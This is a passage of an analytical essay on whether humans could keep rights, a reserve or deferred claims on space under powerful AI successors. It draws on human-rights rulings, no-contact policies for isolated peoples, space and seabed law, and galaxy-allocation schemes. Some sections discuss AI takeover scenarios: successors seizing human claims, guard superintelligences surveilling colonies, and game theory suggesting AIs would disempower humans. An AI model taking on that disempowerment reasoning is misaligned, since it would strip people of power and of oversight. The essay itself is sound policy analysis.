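Here g is economic growth that respects human rights, and each other term measures how far people enjoy one right, such as food, health or education. The right to development advances when at least one of these rises and none falls. Suppose a mine doubles a village's income and raises school attendance from 70% to 80%, but pollutes the river, and the share of villagers with clean water falls from 60% to 50%. Under Sengupta's rule, the village has not advanced, and no rise in income would change that. A government would also have to protect the water.

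This gives the right definite content. In Sengupta's account, each state is primarily responsible for its own people, and other states are obliged to help. But somebody still has to choose the indicators, and the duty to help other countries remains vague. The Endorois case avoided this problem because the right belonged to a particular community and its own government owed the duty.

Donnelly's charge that the right adds nothing has more force in that case. Kenya had also violated the Endorois's rights to property, religion, culture and natural resources, and those findings could have supported most of the remedies without Article 22. Article 22 added the requirement that people's choices should improve. In a static reserve, that requirement would matter more than the other rights, because people might keep all their existing property and still have no way to advance.

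### Applying the right to humans and their successors

No treaty or court applies this right to AI systems, so extending it to the successors is an analogy. The requirement of participation is the easiest part to extend. Human negotiators might understand a superintelligent successor's draft agreement no better than the Endorois's representatives understood the government's papers. The African Commission made the stronger party responsible for explaining the terms. If the successors had the same duty, they would have to make sure people knew what they were giving up and consented to it before fixing the human share.

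The requirement of fair distribution carries over only partly to a world led by AI. The African Commission relied on a ruling by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about the Saramaka people of Suriname, who had not traditionally used the gold under their land. That court still required Suriname to consult them about mining and give them a reasonable share of the benefits, because mining would affect the waterways they depended on. By analogy, humans could demand a share of the proceeds if the successors mined the Earth or built solar collectors that dimmed its sunlight. Humans could not use this reasoning to claim anything from a galaxy that no human had ever used.

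The entitlement to progress also applies to humans in a world led by AI, though this is less certain. The Commission's objection to food aid suggests that keeping humans comfortable would not be enough if they could never improve their position. But the Endorois were poor, and Kenya's actions had made them poorer. A court might reason differently about people who were already healthy and rich, and whose lives the successors had not made worse.

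Other parts of the law have no counterpart in a world led by AI. States are formally equal and each has one vote in the General Assembly, which is how poorer countries could adopt the Declaration over the objection of the United States. Humans could not rely on such a majority if their AI successors held most of the power and could ignore a vote.

The Endorois were also citizens of Kenya, the state they complained about, so it already had a duty towards them and they could vote for its leaders. Humans might not be members of the successors' society. How much the successors owed humans would then depend on whether the successors resembled a government or a neighbouring country. If they only lived nearby, they might have only a duty to cooperate. But if they policed human borders and limited what humans could build, they would be acting as a government, and it would be reasonable to hold them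 to a government's duties.

Finally, humans might have no court like the one that ruled for the Anishinaabe, and even a court might not be enough. Kenya had joined the African Charter and took part in the hearings, yet it mostly did not comply with the ruling for the Ogiek. It could have complied without much sacrifice, since the renovation of its State House reportedly received more than five times as much money in 2025 as Kenya owed the Ogiek, according to Claridge. Successors who could easily provide a larger human share might likewise ignore an order to do so.

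### Constant improvement is not unlimited growth

On its face, "constant improvement" might seem to require growth without end, but things can improve forever without passing a fixed limit. Suppose people's well-being is 70 on a scale that ends at 100, and each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n generations, the score is:

100 − 30 × 0.9ⁿ

It reaches about 89.5 after ten generations and 99.8 after fifty. Every generation is better off than the one before, but none gets more than 30 points above the start. Many of the indicators Sengupta had in mind also have a maximum. Literacy, for example, cannot rise above 100%. Income and length of life have no obvious maximum, but the Declaration does not set a rate at which they must rise.

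The needs of others also limit this right. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which Subedi quotes, requires development to meet the needs of present and future generations equitably. Conscious successors could claim the same right if they counted as persons or peoples. The existing texts do not settle whether such successors would count, since governments wrote the texts with only humans in mind.

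The law therefore supports a fair chance to advance, but not unlimited growth. Of the two limits in the opening offer, the ban on consuming more than today is harder to defend because it would keep a poor farmer poor, which contradicts the Declaration's definition of development. A limit on territory could be compatible with the right if humans had freely agreed to it, shared in the benefits of any use that affected them, and still had enough room to improve their lives.

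## What policies of no contact with isolated peoples show

Small groups of people, most of them in the Amazon, avoid nearly all contact with outsiders, and several states now forbid anyone to seek them out. These states leave a weaker society alone beside a far stronger one. The groups' territories look at first like small, static reserves, and someone who wanted to confine humanity to such a reserve could cite them as a precedent.

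### Why Brazil stopped seeking contact

For decades, Brazilian officials tried to draw isolated groups out of the forest. Aircraft dropped axes and blankets near a village, and teams then hung knives and pans along its trails until somebody came to meet them. In 1981, Sydney Possuelo of Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, prepared to contact the Arara with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, determined that nobody would die. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a global survey by Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, quotes his account that diseases arrived and people died anyway.

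Brazilian specialists met in 1987 and concluded that contact teams were "the spearhead of a complex, cold and determined society" and were often leading people to their deaths. Funai then began to protect the land of isolated groups and let those groups decide whether to make contact.

People who have never been exposed to flu or measles have no immunity, so whole families fall ill together and nobody is left to find food. In 1973, some Cinta Larga men in Brazil followed the sound of a plane to a new town. A larger party then went out of curiosity and camped across the river. Of the 69 who made the journey, 38 died of disease, and the survivors carried the infection home. Contact that people choose can therefore be as deadly as contact forced on them.

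The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, gives figures for three peoples in Peru. The table also includes two Brazilian cases from Survival International's survey.

| People | Time of contact | Deaths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cinta Larga party, Brazil | 1973 | 38 of 69 |
| Matis, Brazil | 1970s | More than half within a year |
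| Nahua, Peru | 1984 | Almost half within six months |
| Nanti, Peru | From the 1970s | 30 to 50% |
| Chitonahua, Peru | From the mid-1990s | About 25% |

Supporters of no contact also appeal to self-determination, the right of a people to decide how it lives. Nobody can ask an isolated group what it wants, so officials have to infer its wishes from its behaviour. Some groups block paths with crossed spears or fire warning arrows, and others flee. Many probably descend from people who escaped slavery and massacres during the rubber boom about a century ago, so they are likely avoiding outsiders on purpose.

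### India's island and Peru's reserves

India made North Sentinel Island, about the size of Manhattan, a tribal reserve in 1956, but officials kept visiting with gifts for decades. In 1974, they left a doll and a pig on the shore. The islanders speared both and shot a film-maker in the thigh. India has made no formal attempt at contact since 1988, according to *Why Revealing Uncontacted Tribes May Help Save Them* (Wallace, 2018), though Survival International dates the last attempts to the late 1990s. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018.

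India's reasons differ somewhat from Brazil's. Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* quotes an Indian officer who described uncontacted peoples as a "treasure". People guard a treasure because they value it, so this reason for protecting uncontacted peoples does not depend on what those peoples want. The article also raises the questions of how long such a small population can stay healthy and how anyone could deliver medical care after an accident or a natural disaster.

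Peru has protected isolated peoples by law since 2006. By 2015, it had five reserves covering 2.8 million hectares, but another five proposed reserves, covering 3.9 million, had been pending for years. Protection inside the existing reserves was also weak. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* reports that Peru had opened about a third of the reserve where the Nahua and Nanti live to gas extraction. Three wells were already operating there when the government approved 21 more in January 2014. In 2023, Indigenous organisations campaigned against a bill that would have let the state revoke reserves, according to Scoop's *Peru & Brazil’s Indigenous People Join Forces To Combat “Genocide Bill”*.

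### How many groups remain

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. In 2000 it estimated at least 70, and it attributes the rise largely to better evidence. Other counts are lower. In 2016, Time reported that Funai aimed to protect about 50 to 100. The groups range in size from a few survivors to about 750 Mashco Piro in Peru.

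Logging threatens 64% of the groups, mining 41%, drug trafficking 32% and missionaries 16%. Survival International expects more than 90 groups to disappear within ten years if nobody stops these activities. This forecast is a campaigning organisation's judgement, but deaths after earlier contacts make it hard to dismiss.

### The judgment against Ecuador

In March 2025, an international court ruled on the rights of isolated peoples for the first time. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) summarises the case, which concerned the Tagaeri and Taromenane of the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1999, Ecuador created a zone for them and permanently banned oil drilling and other extraction there. It did not fix the boundary until 2007, when it added a ten-kilometre buffer. A company with rights to a nearby oil field argued that it could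 explore the field, despite signs of isolated people there, because the field lay outside both the zone and the buffer.

Other Indigenous people or outsiders attacked the isolated groups in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the 2013 attack, they carried off two sisters, aged about six and two.

The court found that Ecuador had violated the groups' rights, including those to property, self-determination, health and life. It started from the principle of no contact and respect for a group's choice to remain isolated. A state must take the precautions needed to avoid contact and must stop others from undermining that choice. Precaution matters because evidence about where isolated people live is always incomplete, and a government that waited for proof would often act too late.

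On territory, the judges accepted that a protected zone with a buffer can work. But they found that Ecuador had marked the boundary carelessly and failed to keep intruders out. It also needed a way to determine whether the zone should expand, since the people inside it move around. Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025) describes this as an order to expand the protected areas, but the court's own summary is more conditional. Three of the seven judges dissented at least in part.

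According to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*, Ecuador must also ensure that new or renewed oil operations do not affect isolated peoples. It is uncertain whether Ecuador, which must carry out the orders itself, will comply, since it took eight years to draw one boundary. In Kenya, the Endorois are still waiting for the state to return their land.

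The court treated the sisters as people with rights of their own. Officials had let them be separated, had at first left them with their attackers, and had made decisions about their future without considering their opinions. The state still had a duty to respect the sisters' wishes after they were forced out of isolation.

### The case for planned contact

Some anthropologists think that no-contact policies only postpone the deaths. Walker and Hill (2015), in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, argued that isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run. Inbreeding and epidemics threaten small populations, and governments cannot keep miners and loggers out. Sooner or later somebody will bring in a disease when no doctor is nearby. Walker and Hill wanted governments to make contact first, with interpreters and a medical team that would stay for more than a year.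 They thought this could prevent almost all deaths.

They also doubted that the groups would choose isolation if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre or slavery. Kim Hill, the editorial's second author, had worked with such peoples for nearly 30 years. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* reports that he found people often said after peaceful contact that they had hidden out of fear, and that they appreciated the medical care and company it brought.

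The editorial drew fierce replies. David Hill pointed out that the Nahua, one of its examples of peaceful contact, lost almost half their people. Another example was the Aché of Paraguay, but an Aché organisation was among the ten Indigenous groups that signed Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*, which called the proposal "dangerous and illegal". Feather (2015) warned in *Isolated tribes* that oil companies and loggers would take over any contact programme to get at the land. Funai's experts also rejected the plan as a violation of these peoples' right to determine their own lives.

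Whether planned contact is justified depends largely on how safe doctors could make it. Suppose unplanned contact kills half of a group and planned contact kills a tenth. Planned contact then saves lives only if the chance of unplanned contact is above 20%. If that risk is 1% a year, it reaches 20% after about 22 years. If guards reduce it to 0.1% a year, it takes about 220 years to reach 20%.

Walker and Hill's argument is therefore strongest where a state cannot protect the land. But a state that weak is unlikely to keep a medical team in the forest for a year, and David Hill notes that Peru was already failing to care for recently contacted people. He also found that only one of the five most recent lasting contacts in Peru might have been accidental. Missionaries, loggers or energy companies had sought most of the others, and governments can forbid them from seeking contact.

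The calculation also leaves out what the group wants. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when surgery would probably save her life.

### Medicine that nobody has offered

Malik (2011) raises a different objection in *No Contact*, arguing that governments withhold vaccines and surgery from people who have never had the chance to choose them, and then congratulate themselves on respecting other cultures. He borrows a thought experiment from the political theorist Norman Geras, in which humans on a distant world, with far better technology than ours, discover us. Do they owe it to us to stay away because contact might disrupt our culture, or should they help us reach their level if we want to?

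One reader replied that the policy restricts outsiders, not the groups themselves. Many of the groups live within a few days' walk of a settlement and could come out if they wished. This answers the charge that the policy confines them, but not the whole objection, because a mother can know where a village is without knowing that a nurse there could cure her child. Crossed spears on a path are good evidence that people do not want loggers or missionaries, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse a vaccine nobody has described to them.

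People who have lived both in isolation and in contact with outsiders disagree about which is better. Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, told Survival International that he would advise his isolated relatives to stay in the forest, because there was nothing outside for them. People interviewed by Kim Hill spoke more favourably of life after contact. Neither set of interviews is a random sample, and both leave out people who died of disease after contact.

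Malik also suspects that the real aim of no-contact policies is to preserve cultures unchanged, and he quotes Possuelo's comparison of isolated peoples with threatened animal species. If that were the aim, a family that left the forest to live in a town would be a failure of the policy, but not if the aim is to protect the family's choice. Possuelo himself told Survival International in 2019 that if a group no longer wanted to be left alone, "we'll respect that right."

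Brazil officially takes this second view. *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes a test of it in November 2026, when about 20 isolated Awá came to the edge of a village in the state of Maranhão. They apparently asked a government team for yams and took them back into the forest. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said it did not encourage contact but protected the Awá's right to decide, and that a brief meeting did not mean they had given up their isolation. Health workers went to the area in case of infection. *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) reports that members of the group kept appearing over the following days.

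### How far a human reserve would resemble this

A human reserve on Brazil's model would let the people inside initiate contact. They could accept a medicine from the successors and go home, or leave for good. They would also need enough security to choose freely. Nobody knows exactly why the Awá came out of isolation, but loggers and hunters have been invading their forest for decades. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) describes the Txapanawa's arrival at a Brazilian village in 2014. They had apparently fled an attack, probably by drug traffickers.

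The policy also allows isolated groups to change how they live. Most have acquired metal tools such as axes, which Brazil does not confiscate, and some became nomadic to avoid invaders. The policy has no equivalent to the opening offer's ban on consuming more than today, so no-contact policies do not support the static reserve.

These policies also do not limit people to the land they are using. In Brazil, 88 isolated groups and their Indigenous neighbours live on 75 million hectares that the state recognises at least partly as Indigenous land. That is about 9% of the country, a far larger fraction than the successors would give up by leaving humans a whole solar system. But no-contact policies, unlike the Robinson Treaties, promise no payments from what the state earns outside the protected land. They support giving humans a secure home with room for change, but not a claim on distant galaxies.

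The biggest difference from isolated peoples is that humans in a reserve would know much of what they were being denied. An isolated hunter may never have heard of antibiotics, but people in a reserve could read about spaceflight and watch the successors build around other stars. They could also say what they wanted, so the successors would not have to infer it from gestures such as crossed spears. If humans asked to expand, the successors could not refuse on the grounds that they were respecting human choices.

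Some of the successors' inventions might still be as hard for humans to imagine as a vaccine is for someone who has never heard of germs. One reason Brazil doesn't send people into the forest to explain vaccines is that the visitors could start an epidemic. The successors could avoid that risk by describing their inventions over the radio.

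## Could humans hold a claim on space for later use?

People who hear by radio what exists beyond their borders may want some of it long before they can use it. A deferred claim, held now and exercised later, could let the successors expand first while keeping part of space available to humans. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists deciding in advance how to allocate property as one of the more promising ways to avoid the worst outcomes in space. Nobody has tried this with stars, but governments have tried it with the seabed and satellite orbits.

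### What space law lets anyone keep

Existing law gives nobody a share of space to keep for later. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by any means. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use it. A country that has never launched a rocket keeps that freedom, but it can't stop others from using up what it hoped to use later. If the successors had the same freedom, they would get to almost everything before humans did.

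Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space. It would not cover AI successors that belonged to no state. Any party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

The Moon Agreement (1979) comes closer to a deferred claim. Article 11 calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and forbids anyone to own resources still in place. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime that shares the benefits equitably, with special regard for developing countries. The Agreement also applies to the rest of the solar system, but not beyond it. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

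Since 2015, American law has let citizens own whatever they extract in space. The US government holds that this is compatible with Article II, much as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The Economic Report of the President's *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) argued that property rights would be critical for attracting long-term investment. The White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (November 2026) called it America's destiny to expand beyond the Earth. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) quotes the White House document's declaration that the solar system is open to "a permanent presence by American citizens", and suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones.

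A UN working group circulated a first draft of principles on space resources in 2025 and has until 2027 to finish them, but they would only be recommendations. Governments still disagree about how much the countries that mine should share the benefits with those that can't. Forethought warns that a country or company that grabbed unowned resources early could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one.

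### Half of every mine

The law of the sea has a working system of deferred claims. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the deep seabed outside national waters is also the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority issues contracts to explore and mine it. An applicant must propose an area big enough for two mines, survey it, and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company, and the applicant gets the other.

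This is how two children share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. The method has a useful property if the one who cuts knows much more. Suppose the successors divided a region into two lots that looked equal to humans, but one secretly held a fraction v of the value. If humans chose by tossing a coin, they would on average get:

½ × v + ½ × (1 − v) = ½

The average does not depend on v, so the successors would gain nothing on average from hiding what they knew. With 10,000 lots and one random draw, humans would get 0.01% on average, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Humans could draw several smaller lots to reduce the risk of one bad draw.

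The reserved areas have done less for developing countries than their designers hoped. Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati and the Cook Islands have all sponsored exploration in them, but Nauru and Tonga sponsored companies that a Canadian firm, now called The Metals Company, came to own. The Enterprise has never mined anything. Under a 1994 agreement, if the Enterprise doesn't apply for a reserved area within 15 years of the area being reserved, or of the Enterprise starting to operate independently, whichever is later, the original applicant can apply for it. A similar clause would be dangerous for humans, who might need far longer than 15 years to reach their share of space.

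For some newer types of deposit, applicants can offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead of a reserved area. Most have done so, which suggests that miners would rather share a business than give up half of a site they have paid to survey.

The United States, which has never joined the Convention, challenged this system in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine 25,160 square kilometres of the Pacific. Under Nauru's sponsorship, the company had been exploring a block of that size, which the Authority had reserved for developing countries. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorise mining there on its own, and in July its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January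 2026, the American regulator combined exploration and mining applications into one procedure, and the company applied again, for a larger area.

The dispute shows the risk of relying on a deferred claim. The Authority could refuse to renew the company's contracts, but it had no ships to stop the mining and no power over a country that never signed. A human claim would be just as exposed if some of the successors stayed outside the agreement.

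### An orbital position for every country

Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay over the same spot on the ground. Two satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together, so good positions are limited. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, normally gives priority to whoever files first, but filers lose that priority if they do not bring a satellite into use within seven years.

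Poorer countries feared that no orbital positions would be left by the time they could afford satellites. In 1976, eight countries on the equator declared that they owned the stretches of orbit above them, but the space powers ignored them. A 1988 conference then adopted a plan that gives every member state at least one position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth for serving its own territory. A country doesn't have to launch anything to keep its allotment.

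The allotment plan is still in force almost four decades later, though many countries have never used their positions. The main threat to the allotted positions has been interference, which can gradually build up as other operators add satellites in the same bands, even if they stay within interference limits. In 2019, governments gave special priority to countries, most of them developing, whose positions in a related plan for satellite television had deteriorated in this way.

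A settlement with AI successors would lack two features that helped the plan last. First, operators who ignore the plan risk interference with their own satellites, so even the richest have a reason to comply. Humans might have no comparable way to inconvenience the successors. Second, an orbital position can be fully reused after a satellite leaves it, whereas dismantling a star for its matter would destroy it permanently.

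### How *AI 2040* would divide the galaxies

The AI Futures Project's scenario has the most detailed recent scheme for dividing space. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the team moved the auctions for galaxies out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find them weird. The details are in the epilogue and in a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, which the project files under "speculative analysis".

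People may trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, so the supplement considers making them wait before they can sell, though it calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The team worries that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the crucial years competing for it instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

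Tranches would let later generations, who will know more, make most of the decisions. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the tenth tranche would come after ten billion years. By then, about four-fifths of the galaxies now within reach would be out of reach, unless somebody had already travelled to them. Postponing the decision about who owns a galaxy therefore requires someone to go there first and look after it.

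The tranches would also need a default in case the parties never agreed. When talks fail on Earth, people can usually keep what they own. But nobody owns the galaxies, so whoever could seize them fastest would gain the most if talks failed. If humans already held a claim to part of every tranche, the successors could not enlarge their share by letting the talks fail.

The scenario limits what claim-holders could do by banning slavery and torture everywhere. As one reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out, the supplement concedes that defining these terms precisely "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Another reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists, who might use AI to keep their descendants faithful forever. A third replied that live-and-let-live has worked better than most other deals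 people have tried.

The critic of the epilogue who proposes allocating space in shells of 1,000 light-years would also forbid people to sell, pledge or lease their shares, even indirectly. A competition or civic process would decide each later round. Assuming one star for every 250 cubic light-years, the first allocation would contain at most 17 million stars, or about one for every 500 people alive. The shells would reach the edge of the region Ord calculates is reachable after about 16.5 million rounds. Mistakes in one round could be corrected in the next, unless someone had become strong enough in the meantime to win every round.

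### If people could sell their claims

Russia tried something similar in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was high, few people could judge what the companies were worth, and many sold their vouchers for less than $20. At that price, the roughly 144 million vouchers were worth under $3 billion in total. Within a decade, a few owners controlled much of Russian industry, though some of the largest fortunes came from a separate series of auctions in 1995.

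The United States tried a waiting period under the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided tribal land among individual Native Americans and barred them from selling their plots for 25 years. In 1906, Congress let officials end the wait early for people they judged competent. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Sales of individual plots made up a minority of the loss. Most of the rest was land that the government had not assigned to anyone, which it called "surplus" and opened to settlers. Humans with a deferred claim would own a great deal of space they were not using, and the successors might call it surplus to justify taking it.

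It is unclear what a claim to a galaxy would fetch. One reader of the AI Futures Project doubted that most people could sell at all, because there would not be enough money on Earth to buy so many claims. A shortage of money could also mean very low prices. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, buyers spend 1% of it on claims, and a tenth of humanity wants to sell, each seller would get about $6,000 for roughly two galaxies. There is already at least some demand. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner said he was saving money to buy galaxies, according to *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026).

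Successors would have the greatest advantage as buyers, because they would know far better than any human what a galaxy was worth to them. A ban on selling to them would protect people from bad bargains, but it would also stop a dying patient from trading a galaxy she will never see for treatment she needs now. The farmer in a poor country might want to make a similar trade. Guaranteeing everyone medicine and a decent income would remove most of the pressure to sell, and would require far less from the successors than giving up a galaxy.

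The law already limits the sale of some things people may need later. Americans cannot assign their future Social Security benefits to a creditor, for example. A weaker rule could let people lease their claims for a limited time but not sell them, so that one generation's poor judgement would not bind the next.

### A guard on every probe

A claim to a distant star is worth little unless someone already there can keep others off it. If an intruder occupied a galaxy two million light-years away, humans would not find out for two million years, and a fleet would need at least another two million to get there.

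Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes up a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe leaving for another star system should carry an AI guard. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts and protects property. Forethought's guard would be a superintelligence that stays more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would watch large industrial sites and any new superintelligence the colonists built. No probe could leave the system without a copy of the guard aboard. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves, and could ask the guard to enforce contracts with people in other systems.

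The guard would have to prevent theft and three other kinds of harm. Colonists might waste whole stars racing each other to new territory, which Forethought calls "burning the cosmic commons". They might create enormous amounts of suffering. Or they might destroy everything around them, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light. Nobody knows if that is physically possible, but Forethought quotes one estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could do it on purpose.

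Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole of the future, to be well below one. With 10²¹ star systems, a guard that failed in one system in a trillion would still fail a billion times. Present technology is far less reliable than this requires, though Forethought thinks backups, error correction and formally verified software might eventually be enough.

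The guards would also have to be aboard the probes from the start. Suppose a probe without one leaves at 99% of the speed of light, and a guard follows 100 years later at 99.9%. The guard would start 99 light-years behind and gain 0.009 light-years each year, so it would take 11,000 years to catch up. By then the probe could have passed or settled a great many stars. For guards to protect their claims, humans would have to agree on the rules before the successors launched anything that fast.

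Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The proposal would lock in a set of rules, and bad rules could prevent moral progress for a very long time. If all the guards were identical, one bug could put every colony at risk, but using many designs would make it more likely that one of them was flawed. The guards would need extensive surveillance, which would make some people feel less free. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules. It suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but nobody would then be left to prevent suffering.

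The guards' loyalty matters even more for humans with a deferred claim. Forethought leaves open who would write the rules and who could vote to change them. If the successors had most of the votes, they could pass a rule that opened unused human stars to anyone, and the guards would enforce it. To prevent this, the human claim would have to be among the terms that no vote could change.

### Would property survive at all?

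Everything so far assumes that the successors would respect property. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the expectation that shares in OpenAI will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. Property depends on courts, police and habits that people maintain, and a superintelligence might have no use for any of them.

One reply posted under *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that nobody will get anything if AI is misaligned. But it considers AI unlikely to redistribute all wealth for the moral good, because developers are not trying to build such AI. They train systems to follow a specification in the spirit the company intended. Those systems could well leave existing ownership alone, so property would survive in some futures and not in others. The successors considered here hold power in their own right, which makes them less likely to preserve human titles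 just because they were told to.

AI systems might still have their own reasons to respect a human claim. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though both would lose heavily from the fight. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides could then gain from many small trades over a long period, and attacking would put those gains at risk. They think that giving AI systems only a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to prevent conflict.

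The argument can be put as a simple condition. Let b be what the successors gain each year from a system of property that includes humans, r the rate at which they discount the future, and c what they would gain by seizing the human claim. They have a reason to respect it as long as:

b / r > c

If b is 1 unit a year and r is 2%, the system is worth 50 units to the AIs, so they would respect a claim worth 40 and seize one worth 60. A large claim is therefore at greater risk than a small one. The value of b would also fall as humans had less to offer in trade, which is likely to happen before they use their share.

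The successors might keep the property system going because they need it among themselves. If taking humans' stars made every successor worry about its own, b would stay high. But property owners have often protected each other and excluded everyone else. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court recognised titles that came from European discovery and held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Humans would be safer if the same rules and guards protected both their claims and the successors', so that nobody could cancel one without weakening the other.

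Waiting is also dangerous, because even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. For a claim to have a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.007%. People should therefore prefer a smaller claim that they can begin to use within decades to a much larger one that they cannot use for millennia.

### Untouched stars or a share of the output

A deferred claim could be to stars that the successors leave alone, to stars that they may use until humans want them, or to a share of what the successors produce.

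| Form of claim | What the successors give up | How humans could check |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched stars | All the matter and light, from the start | Telescopes |
| Stars on loan until a fixed date | Whatever is left after that date | An inspection when the loan ends |
| A share of output | A fraction of each year's production | Accounts, meters and audits |

A share of output would take the least from the successors, and the difference would be greatest at the start, when they had only one star. Leaving the Sun untouched would then deprive them of nearly all their energy. Giving humans 1% of its output would leave the successors with 99% and still provide humans with about 200 billion times as much energy as humanity uses now. The successors could also supply this share from whichever source was most convenient.

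Once the successors had spread widely, it would matter much less which form they chose. Suppose humans hold a million stars like the Sun and start using them after a million years. Collecting the light in the meantime would give the successors as much energy as 100 such stars emit in their lifetimes, or one ten-thousandth of what the million stars will produce. A loan could let the successors avoid that small loss, but they would have to leave the stars intact, as in Jefferson's usufruct.

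Untouched stars are much easier to check than output. If the successors surrounded a star with solar collectors, it would dim in visible light and glow in the infrared. Human astronomers could see this, though for a star 1,000 light-years away they would see it 1,000 years late. Forethought illustrates the problem with output through Earl on Earth, who pays Andy in the Andromeda galaxy to run copies of Earl. From Earth, computers running Earl would look much the same as computers running something else, and Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he found out that Andy had cheated. The Robinson Treaties had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the two sides could not agree on what the land had earned.

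Distance also limits what the successors could deliver. They could send energy or goods within the solar system, but shipping them from another galaxy would be slow and wasteful. A combination would suit both sides best. Near the Sun, humans would receive a share of output, because they could inspect the meters there and giving up a whole star would hurt the successors most. Further away, humans would hold untouched stars.

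Humans would have to defend the untouched stars early. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources. If use doubles every 20 years, it will grow from an eighth to everything in 60 years. Successors whose use grew by 10% a year would reach that point in 22 years. A court that took as long as Canada's did over the Robinson Treaties would rule long after the resources were gone.

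*The Value of Science in Space Exploration* (2020), by the philosopher James Schwartz, argues that there is no need to hurry to settle space, and the argument does not depend on anyone's property. Spreading out might one day protect humanity from extinction, but early settlements could not do that because they would depend on Earth for a long time. Meanwhile, settlers and miners could contaminate or destroy places that scientists have barely studied. Schwartz would let science come first and protect a wide range of sites, including those with no prospect of life.

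Schwartz was writing about human settlers, but the argument applies at least as well to successors who could reach and transform other planets much faster. If they cared about knowledge, they would have their own reason to study a planet before dismantling it, and humans could ask them to leave good examples of every kind of world intact. But the argument weakens as the successors learn more. If they could survey a star system thoroughly in ten years, they would have little scientific reason to leave it alone for a million years after that.
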